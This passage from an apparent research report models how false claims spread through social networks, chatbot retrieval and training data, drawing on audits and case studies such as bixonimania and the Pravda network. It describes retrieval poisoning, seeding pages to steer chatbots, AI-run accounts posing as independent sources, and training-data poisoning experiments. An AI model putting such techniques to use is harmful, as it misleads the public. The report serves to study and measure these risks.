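where i is the number of members who have posted, b is the number of ordinary groups for each credulous one (99), and g is how many times faster the credulous groups pass it on (10). The result is 1.1 with one poster, 1.8 with two, 5.5 with three and 9.2 with four. It looks as though members become far more receptive once three others have posted. In fact, a group with three posters is probably one of the credulous ones, because ordinary groups rarely get that far.

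St-Onge and colleagues tested this on a network of high-school contacts and on emails within a European research institution. They simulated a simple contagion whose strength differed between groups, and fitted a model that ignored the differences. The fitted model made every simulation look like a complex contagion. This false effect is stable early in an outbreak but later breaks down, and a model fitted to the early data then predicts much faster growth than occurs.

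The bias can reverse the true shape of the curve. In *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*, Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 20 in which each further adopter had less effect than the one before. The pooled data still showed a threshold at around nine adopters. They call this a Simpson's contagion, after the statistical paradox in which a trend in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups.

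Differences between individuals can bend the curve the other way. People who share readily repost after one or two exposures, so those who have seen a claim ten times without reposting are mostly people who rarely share anything. This could also explain why retweeting rose so slowly with exposure in the bot experiment.

Homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected, causes a related problem. A wreck diver probably follows other wreck divers, and one who posts the barge story after four of them have done so might have posted it after seeing just one post. Outside events can cause the same problem without any influence between friends. Friends of a local radio station's listeners are likely to be listeners themselves, so if the station mentions the barge, people who see many posts about it will also post more often.

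### Replies to the objection

Randomly assigning how many sources people see is the most direct test, because it makes those who see one source and those who see several alike on average. Shamsaddini and Rahimian consider Centola's randomised trial, which compared how fast a behaviour spread on clustered and random networks, to be some of the strongest evidence for complex contagion. They note that studies cited in favour of complex contagion still find a substantial chance of adoption after a single source.

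Without an experiment, a researcher can follow the same groups over time. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues propose comparing two estimates of how much one more adopter raises the total rate of spread. One subtracts the average rate in groups with two adopters from the average in groups with three, and the other takes the same difference within groups of the same type. In the barge story example, the first estimate is 12.9 times the low rate and the second is 5.5 times. The two would be equal if all groups were alike, so a gap suggests hidden differences among them. They also recommend controlling for known differences and fitting mixtures of curves.

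The content of a claim may matter too. Shamsaddini and Rahimian report that Fink and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to 20 popular Nigerian hashtags from 2014. The complex model fitted the politically sensitive hashtags better, while the simple model explained most of the others. This fits the idea that people want to see others share something risky before they do, although politically active users are also especially likely to follow one another.

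The mechanism may not matter for a short forecast. St-Onge and colleagues suggest that a curve that allows for apparent reinforcement can predict the next few days better than a simple one, if the modeller keeps refitting it to recent data. The mechanism does matter for interventions, because hiding two of a reader's four sources will achieve less than the curve predicts if the reinforcement is only apparent.

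### Prior beliefs

Some models produce both kinds of curve by representing how people fit a new claim into what they already believe. In simulations by Aiyappa and colleagues, each person holds three linked beliefs that can be consistent or in conflict. A claim that resolves a conflict spreads like a simple contagion, while a claim that would disturb consistent beliefs has to arrive repeatedly and spreads like a complex contagion. A visitor puzzled by the swimming ban might accept the barge story from one post because it explains the ban, but a resident who knows the real reason would need much more persuasion.

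In the model by Rabb and colleagues, the chance that a stubborn person accepts a message is 1/(1 + e^(4(d − 2))), where d is the message's distance from that person's current belief on the seven-point scale. The chance is 98 per cent at one step, 50 per cent at two and about 2 per cent at three. At six steps it is practically zero, and even ten different sources would make no difference. In a threshold model, by contrast, enough neighbours can persuade anyone. Rabb and colleagues therefore also simulated a media outlet that changed its message in small steps, which they expected to persuade people who would reject a sudden change.

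If prior beliefs work in this way, they are also one of the hidden differences that can mislead a researcher. Visitors in one group chat may all be open to the barge story while residents in another all reject it, so pooling the two chats could produce a false threshold. A survey of what people believed before they saw the claim would help to tell the two groups apart.

### When one operator looks like many sources

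AI-run accounts matter much more if contagion is complex, because one operator can supply all the sources a reader needs before sharing. Suppose an operator can show the barge story up to 1,000 times, and people respond as in the table of adoption curves.

| How the operator spends 1,000 exposures | Expected reposts, simple | Expected reposts, complex |
|---|---|---|
| One post to each of 1,000 people | 100 | 29 |
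| Four posts from one account to each of 250 people | 86 | 7 |
| One post from each of four accounts to each of 250 people | 86 | 111 |

Under simple contagion, the operator does best by reaching as many people as possible, and extra accounts help only by adding exposures. Under complex contagion, four accounts get about 16 times as many reposts as one account that posts the same number of times. The calculation assumes readers believe the accounts are independent.

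The bot experiment is direct evidence that automated accounts can pass as separate people, at least to many Twitter users in 2014. The students wrote the personas and original tweets themselves, and simple scripts automated the rest. A language model could write a different personality and a differently worded story for every account, which would make the common origin harder to notice. This would probably make false social proof easier to produce, but the experiment did not involve language models or measure whether people respond to several AI-written versions of a false claim as they did to the hashtags. The #GiletsJaunes data date from 2018 and 2019, and the classifier results come from simulations, so applying any of these findings to AI-generated claims is an argument by analogy.

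Visitors who all post the same chatbot's answer also look like independent witnesses, though none of them means to deceive anyone. A model of this process needs to count separately, for each person, how many times they saw the claim, how many accounts they saw it from, and how many origins those accounts had. Reposting may depend on the number of accounts, but the number of origins is a better measure of how much evidence the person has.

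An experiment could randomly assign people to see three posts of an AI-generated claim from one account, or one post from each of three accounts. A third group would see the three accounts with a notice that all of them had copied the same chatbot. If the second group reposts more than the first, the number of accounts matters, and the third group would show whether disclosure removes the effect. Further groups that see one, two or four accounts could show whether people need a minimum number of sources before they share, or whether each source independently adds to the chance of sharing. Because reposts are rare, each group would need about 8,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the repost rate from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent.

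## Modelling how chatbots and search engines repeat a false claim

If 1,000 visitors ask a chatbot why Lake Orsen has a swimming ban, how many get the barge story depends on how the program produces its reply. Epidemic models and adoption curves don't describe this process, because in both, one person posts because other people have posted.

### Searching, fetching and repeating

To pass on the barge story from the hiking blog, the chatbot has to search the web, fetch a page that contains the story, and repeat the story as fact instead of rejecting it. The probability of a false answer is therefore

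P = s × f × a

Here s is the probability that the program searches, f is the probability that a search brings back at least one page with the claim, and a is the probability that the answer then asserts the claim. Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened, so the product is exact even if the steps aren't independent. A chatbot can also produce the claim without fetching it, either from its training text or by making it up, so a full model needs a separate term for those answers.

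Data voids matter because of the second factor. This example assumes, for simplicity, that a chatbot picks five pages at random from all those relevant to a question. The number five is invented, as are the other values in this table.

| | Lake Orsen | Moon landings |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant pages | 5 | 1,000 |
| Pages with the false claim | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of searching (s) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of fetching the claim (f) | 1 | 0.015 |
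| Probability of asserting it (a) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| False answers per 1,000 questions | 240 | 0.6 |

One blog post is enough to put the barge story among the fetched pages every time. It would take about 150 pages to have an even chance of getting a false claim about the moon landings fetched, and even then the other fetched pages would usually contradict it. Real search engines favour established sites rather than choosing at random. This raises the number of pages needed, although an operator who knows how the ranking works may need fewer.

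The last two factors tend to be high for the same questions, so multiplying the average s, f and a gives the wrong average for P. If half of all questions resemble Lake Orsen and half resemble the moon landings, the true average of P is 0.12, but multiplying the averages gives only 0.07. A modeller should calculate P for each topic before averaging.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that tracks disinformation sites, measured repetition in real data voids for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Its researchers wrote questions about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers to questions about false or contested claims. The claim appeared in 70 per cent of Claude's answers and 71 per cent of Mistral's. Claude presented it as true in 28 per cent of the answers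 where it appeared, and Mistral in 48 per cent, so P as defined here is about 0.20 for Claude and 0.34 for Mistral. Counting every mention as a repetition would make P about three and a half times as high for Claude and twice as high for Mistral.

### Why this is a broadcast

In a contagion, each case makes further cases more likely. The thousandth visitor to ask about Lake Orsen is no more likely to get the barge story because 240 earlier visitors got it. The number of false answers simply follows the number of questions:

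false answers per day = questions per day × P

With 100 questions a day and P at 0.24, about 24 people get the story every day until someone changes the blog, the search ranking or the chatbot. The equation has no threshold or peak, and susceptible people don't run out as long as new visitors keep arriving. Epidemiologists call this pattern a common-source outbreak, as when a street falls ill from one contaminated well. If the blog disappears and the chatbot hasn't learned the story in training, the false answers stop almost at once, whereas a contagion with an R just below 1 would fade slowly.

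People can still add some feedback. Suppose 2 per cent of the visitors who get the barge story post it, each of these seeds leads to two postings in all, and every second posting prompts one reader to ask the chatbot. One false answer then causes 0.02 new questions and, at P = 0.24, about 0.005 new false answers. The feedback would have to be about 200 times stronger to keep the story going without other visitors. Feedback through copied pages is more plausible in a data void. If other sites copy the blog, most of the five fetched pages may contain the barge story, and the chatbot may assert it more often when several pages repeat it.

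A few web pages can also shape the answers to many different questions. Hal Triedman and two colleagues studied deep-research agents, AI systems that run many searches and write a report. According to Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents*, these agents often rely on a handful of Reddit and Wikipedia pages for an entire topic, however the user phrases the question. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page led the agents to recommend products that don't exist. Such a page may have a high f across hundreds of questions, so a model that treats each question's sources as independent will underestimate how often one bad edit reaches people.

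### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to test how a false claim passes from its first mention to a chatbot's answer. She was teaching students where language models get their data and wanted an example they could trace. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly causes sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time.

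In early 2024 Osmanovic Thunström's team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström lists further clues that the work was fake: the author's university and its city don't exist, the methods section describes 50 "made-up individuals", and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one of the papers states that the whole paper is made up.

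By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out the others.

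The model accounts for this difference. A question that contains the word "bixonimania" is a perfect data void because only the fake pages match it, so f is close to 1. A question about pink eyelids matches thousands of competing pages.

Nobody had used the word for a disease before the experiment, so the chatbots' answers must trace back to the team's pages. But the published accounts include striking answers without the number of questions the team asked, so a modeller can't estimate P from them. They also don't establish how the claim got into the answers. Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result to Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers train on. But the answers appeared within weeks or months of the posts, and developers seldom collect text and train a new model that quickly, so live search is the likelier route for most of the answers.

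Human researchers then made the claim look better supported. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* recounts that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström says the *Cureus* paper called bixonimania an emerging condition, and that chatbots then treated it as better established. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, and the preprint server has removed both preprints. Chatbots' answers about the disease still varied that month, but the retraction came too late in March for those answers to show much about whether it worked.

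### Three recent audits

Audits put a fixed set of questions to several systems and count the false answers. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question about each ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access, which gave 180 chatbot answers.

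NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. When the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. In the sixth paragraph it added that it could find no official confirmation. A single value of a can't capture whether a reader who stops at the second paragraph has been misled.

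The search engines failed more often than the chatbots, although the scoring favoured them. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, even if few readers would click on it. Chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. If the chatbots' citations fairly reflect what they fetched, f was similar for both, and the chatbots did better because they rejected more of what they found.

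However, cited sources do not always support the claims attached to them. According to NPR, research at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources.

The AI summaries that some search engines print above their results did worse than the chatbots, and they failed to challenge false claims more often than the ordinary results did. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. However, Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 queries and Bing for fewer than 15, so Bing's failure rate is based on few summaries. For a search engine, the first factor in the model is the chance that a summary appears, and Bing's lower chance partly offsets its higher failure rate.

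*GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, describes "RAG poisoning", the deliberate manipulation of pages that AI systems retrieve. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, or answering from fetched pages.) Its test case was the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation that presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the US have imposed sanctions on it.

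The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles, including the claim that Ukraine puts soldiers' corpses into meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that they wrote prompts in English, German and French for five models. In *AI Manipulation*, Carl Miller (2026) puts the total at 3,000 answers. In 16.6 per cent, or about 500, the model endorsed the claim or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

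An answer can leave out the sanctions without asserting anything false, so the first two figures together don't show that nearly half the answers repeated propaganda. The models were also smaller or older ones, such as GPT-4.1 Mini, which was never the standard ChatGPT model and which OpenAI has since retired. The answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links on a network of sites, so a chatbot or its user could mistake one source for many.

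From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after it. Five of the six had continued from before publication, such as two Gemini models' answers that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. The sixth was a new error in an answer from Grok, which no longer included a made-up remark by Zohran Mamdani but wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

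Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it collected in total, so we can't calculate an error rate from its list. The drop from 33 to six overstates the effect of the fact checks, because chatbots' answers vary from one try to the next. A chatbot that gets a question wrong 30 per cent of the time at random will get it right 70 per cent of the time on a second try, even if nobody publishes a fact check. Asking every question twice before publication would show how much of the improvement was chance. The best evidence that the articles helped is that some of the corrected answers cited them.

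Most of these errors concerned pictures and videos, and OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the files. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its current website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered in the first hours.

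### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 web domains that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argued for NewsGuard that the network is really aimed at machines, and that it floods search engines and web crawlers to change what chatbots tell people. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, as telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". In their audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33.5 per cent of the time, debunked them 48.2 per cent and gave inconclusive answers 18.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

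Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed the rate and the explanation. They criticised NewsGuard for publishing neither its full prompts nor its coding rules, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, and collected 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched stories found only on Pravda sites.

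Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim, and 34, or 8 per cent, cited a Pravda site. The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025) lists the citations by question. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its answers to each of three questions, and in four of eight to another. Grok did so in six of eight answers to one question. No other combination of chatbot and question produced a Pravda citation, and none of the citations came from questions about well-known claims. The 8 per cent average therefore describes almost none of the questions. On a few narrow topics, one chatbot cited Pravda nearly every time, as a hub would.

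Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because no better sources covered those topics. They argue that successful seeding should have produced citations across all kinds of questions, and that an operator targeting data voids would have concentrated on niche stories instead of translating everything.

This reasoning is weaker than the data it relies on. An operator who publishes millions of articles on every subject will fill data voids without knowing where they are. Reliable pages will outrank those articles on well-covered topics, so people will see the articles cited only in the voids. Both explanations predict the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues observed.

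Their data give a better reason not to blame Pravda for most false answers. Only four of the 34 answers that cited the network used it to support a false claim, so 17 of the 21 false answers had no Pravda link. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited Pravda. Its errors may have come from other pages, from its training text, or from a tendency to agree with the question.

The gap between 33 and 5 per cent also exists partly because the two teams tested different chatbots and worded their questions differently. Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, and by then the report and the news coverage of it may have filled some of the voids.

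The published rates as a whole vary widely:

| Audit | Questions about | Share of answers that passed on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, ten chatbots | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, four chatbots | Well-known and obscure Pravda claims | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues for Demos, five models | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 16.6% |
| NPR, six chatbots | Recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | About 25%, including muddled answers |
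| GDI, two models | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 20% and 34% presented it as true |

The auditors chose difficult questions, so these numbers don't measure how often ordinary answers are false. Google told NPR that such queries are rare. In an experiment by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), people who researched political topics with a chatbot improved their knowledge by almost the same amount as people who used a search engine. To estimate how many people a false claim reaches through chatbots, a modeller has to multiply an audit's rate by the number of people who ask that kind of question, which only the companies know.

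### Designs that can separate the explanations

Data voids and deliberate seeding are better treated as two conditions than as rival theories. A void allows a bad page to be fetched, and somebody has to write the page. Bixonimania needed both. The useful question for a model is how much repetition would remain if the operator's pages didn't exist. Several designs address it:

| Design | If the operator's pages cause the repetition | If they don't |
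|---|---|---|
| Ask before and after the pages appear | False answers begin after publication | The rate stays the same |
| Ask about published claims and similar ones that nobody has published | The published claims get more false answers | Both get the same number |
| Remove the operator's sites from the search results | False answers become rarer | Other pages supply the claim |

The middle design would fill the main gap in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. They didn't test invented claims that appear on no website, so they couldn't measure how often a chatbot confirms a false claim without drawing on a web page. They argue that the chatbots are unlikely to have invented the claims independently, because several made the same mistakes. But chatbots that tend to answer yes would also make the same mistakes.

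GDI tried the third design with Claude, blocking 191 sites. The number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Still, the result fits Alyukov and colleagues' account of Pravda, which mostly copies stories from elsewhere, so Claude may still find the originals when Pravda is blocked.

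Separating retrieval from training requires asking the same questions with search on and with search off. In *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile review of the Demos report, flyingpenguin objects that the audit can't distinguish a model that fetched the foundation's articles from one that was trained on them. Training is a possible source, since DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda articles in Common Crawl. If an answer includes a working link to a page newer than the model's training text, the model could only have got that link by searching.

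Citations don't show every page a chatbot fetches. GDI noticed that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, one of which left no citations, so GDI's researchers had to work out the sources from the wording of the answers. A claim can also reach a chatbot through another site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites, so a chatbot could cite Wikipedia for a claim that began on Pravda.

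An audit of answers cannot establish what an operator intended. Dougan's speech is some evidence of intent, but he has a reason to exaggerate his influence.

### Whether ranking programs favour AI-written text

Seeding would become easier if search engines ranked AI-written pages above human-written ones that make the same claims. In the model, this preference is a weight w on each AI-written page in the draw. Suppose a topic has 20 reliable human-written pages and five AI-written pages that make a false claim, and the chatbot makes five independent picks. With no preference, the probability of fetching the claim at least once is 67 per cent. If w is 2, it rises to 87 per cent. The same preference raises f from about 1.5 to 3 per cent for the moon landings, and f is already 100 per cent for Lake Orsen, so the preference would matter most for topics with modest coverage.

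The audits can't measure w because they sorted sources by owner, and a site's owner doesn't reveal whether a person or a program wrote the text. NPR checked for links to governments, and Alyukov and colleagues checked for Pravda domains. The nearest evidence concerns pages that someone may have tailored to machines. According to Miller, 98 per cent of the foundation's pages that Demos examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and the articles were full of statistics and short on hedging, which he says models wrongly treat as signs of authority. According to the flyingpenguin review, a standard WordPress plugin adds the crawler setting automatically, and Demos's page about the report has the same setting. Without a comparison group of ordinary websites, the 98 per cent figure is very weak evidence about ranking.

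Researchers could test this directly by having a language model reword human-written pages without changing their claims, then comparing where a search engine ranks the two versions. They would need to repeat the test whenever the ranking program changes. Without a current result of this kind, a modeller should start with w = 1 and check how much the conclusions change at w = 2.

AI can increase the number of false pages even if ranking programs have no preference. NPR notes that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles since its operators began using generative AI. In the example above, increasing the number of false pages from five to ten at equal weight also raises f from 67 to 87 per cent, so a modeller who sees only the higher f can't tell whether ranking bias or additional false pages caused it.

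## Measuring how a model learns a false claim from its training text

A model trained on the hiking blog may store the barge story in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A modeller who sees a false answer therefore has to work out whether it came from the weights or from a page the model fetched. A claim in the weights lasts at least until the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

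### Ruling out search and guesswork

The obvious way to test whether a model learned a false claim in training is to ask about the claim with search switched off. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models this way, with web search and every other external tool disabled. Checking answers for links is less reliable, because models sometimes search without citing a source.

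A false answer given without search doesn't prove that the model learned it, because a later model could invent the barge as the first chatbot did. To check, the modeller can ask the model about similar lakes that have no such story. If the model mentions a barge in 30 of 100 answers about Lake Orsen and in 4 of 100 about the others, it has probably learned something about Lake Orsen. Repeated mentions of the year 1943 would be stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to produce them by chance.

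Models also give wrong answers about things they have learned correctly. Hu and colleagues described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked the model to choose. In their example, the physicist did not formulate special relativity, but a model may still answer Einstein because writing about relativity nearly always mentions him. Across 2,925 questions, the error rate ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent, depending on the model and its settings. Many of these errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts one at a time. For Lake Orsen, a modeller should therefore also ask the model where the district gets its drinking water.

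Another approach is to give the model the start of the original passage and see whether it continues in the same words. A model can rarely guess a long, distinctive continuation. Waight, Yang and colleagues gave commercial models the first halves of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of them, and completed phrases from general Chinese web text no more often. The comparison is needed because models memorise some text of every kind. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test with 2,000 phrases on newer models, which completed them at much higher rates.

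| Test | Explanation it addresses | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Switch search off | The model fetched the claim | It may have invented the claim afresh |
| Ask about similar subjects | The model guesses the claim from a general pattern | The subjects may differ in other ways |
| Give the start of the original passage | The model is guessing | It may have memorised the text but never use it in ordinary answers |
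| Compare versions of a model | The claim was there all along | Versions differ in size as well as in training text |

### The gap between the true and the false answer

Counting answers is a coarse measure, because a model can move a long way towards a false claim before it starts to state it. Where the developer gives access to a model's probabilities, the modeller can measure the movement directly. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, use the difference

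gap = log p(true answer | prompt) − log p(false answer | prompt)

A positive gap means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Suppose the prompt is "The council bans swimming in Lake Orsen because" and the model gives the true explanation, drinking water, a probability of 0.02 and the false one, the barge, a probability of 0.06. The gap is log(0.02/0.06), or −1.1 in natural logarithms, so the model is three times as likely to give the false explanation as the true one.

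The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones whether or not they are true. This hardly affects *Layer of Truth*, where most answers are a single token, but a sentence about a barge full of artillery shells is much longer than "it supplies drinking water". The modeller can avoid the problem by measuring the same two sentences in an earlier version of the model and reporting the change in the gap between them. If the earlier gap was +0.7, the preference has moved by 1.8 towards the barge.

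The gap also ignores every other wrong answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) instead divides the probability of the right answer by the combined probability of the right answer and all the false ones under consideration. If the model gives drinking water 0.20, the barge 0.10 and nine other false answers 0.05 each, the gap is positive, but the right answer has only 27 per cent of the total.

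### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is nonsense, though scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique. A Russian chemist who uses the name Paralabrax clathratus noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper and commented on it that November on PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published work. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found it in more papers, mostly by authors from Iran. Magazinov suggested that the phrase came from a two-column article of 1959. In that article, "vegetative" ends a line in the left column, opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that reads straight across the page joins them.

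*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the error to two scanned papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. It also reports the error in the English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably because of a mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

The researchers gave several models snippets of the 1950s papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. On one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations were all the nonsense phrase and were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction (a difference of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale).

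Snoswell and colleagues compared what they knew of the models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 most likely learned the phrase from the web archive Common Crawl. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, they could make this comparison only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3. The inference is reasonable but indirect. GPT-3 is also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so GPT-2 could have failed the test even if it had trained on the same pages. Training models of equal size with and without Common Crawl would settle the question, but it would be expensive.

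The tests are much weaker evidence about how the phrase got into scientific papers. Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it in April 2025, and it became more common in the 2020s, when researchers began to write with language models. But the 2017 and 2019 papers appeared before GPT-3, and the concentration of Iranian authors fits the translation error just as well. Copying between papers is a third possibility. Nicholas Wise, who also investigates research fraud, matched the 2022 paper to a Farsi advertisement on Telegram that offered to sell places on its author list. Someone could test the AI explanation by asking models to write or edit methods sections and counting how often they introduce the phrase where the author hadn't used it.

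Publishers responded inconsistently. Springer Nature retracted the 2022 paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review and nonstandard phrases among other problems. MDPI corrected a different paper to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended a 2024 paper in *Industrial Crops and Products*, saying the editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as shorthand for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, although the paper studied cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

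Nobody appears to have published the same test on the models of 2026. Messing's results suggest that newer models are better at reproducing rare passages, which would make them more likely to produce the phrase. But their training text may also include the many articles that explain why it is nonsense. The same model might therefore complete the scanned page with "vegetative electron microscopy" and, when a user asks what the technique is, answer that it doesn't exist. A fair check would use both the old passages and a direct question, with search off. If a model gives the correct explanation only with search on, the error is still in its weights.

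### How much web text reaches a corpus

Other errors, too, are most likely to reach models through Common Crawl. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on a filtered version of it. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 per cent of the tokens in GPT-3's training data. Most developers used versions that other organisations had filtered, such as Google's C4, so a false page that passes one set of filters can end up in the training data of several companies' models. Common Crawl doesn't cover the whole web, though. Its crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, so a small hiking blog may not appear in it.

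In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text from readers' comments on web pages would end up in a training corpus. They simulated the processing a developer would apply to 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the text | 71.9% |
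| The page survives the rules on length, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The paper's introduction gives an overall figure of 0.15 per cent. A modeller studying comments that have already been posted should leave out the first row, which gives about 4 per cent. This also assumes that Common Crawl has collected the page. The filters come from one openly published corpus, and other developers' filters may be looser or stricter. Some developers also have a model reword web text before training on it. In the researchers' test, about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived rewording.

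The surviving share is hard to interpret without knowing what else the corpus contains on the subject. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in one open corpus to state media, but the figure reached 24 per cent among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions. In languages with little web text, a single kind of publisher can supply much of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up 17.8 per cent of web text in Uyghur.

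### Training on false answers to 52 questions

Churina and colleagues studied how the proportion of false text affects what a model learns. They chose 52 facts that Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters had already learned, such as the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit. For each fact, GPT-5 proposed a plausible wrong answer ("ball" instead of "puck"), which the researchers checked. They then had passages about each fact written in the styles of an encyclopedia, a news report, a forum, a social media post and an academic paper, and trained the models further on these passages. In different runs, 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of the passages gave the wrong answer.

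| False passages | Models' false answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Above 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model |

The paper's abstract reports that "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" changes more than 55 per cent of responses, but at 50 per cent poisoning the figure is about half that.

Between 25 and 35 per cent of answers matched neither option, and this proportion changed little. If we assume it was 30 per cent and exclude those answers, the false answer makes up about 10 per cent of the rest when 10 per cent of passages are false, and about 43 per cent when half are. Up to that point, the models' answers came close to the proportions in their training text, with a slight bias towards the truth.

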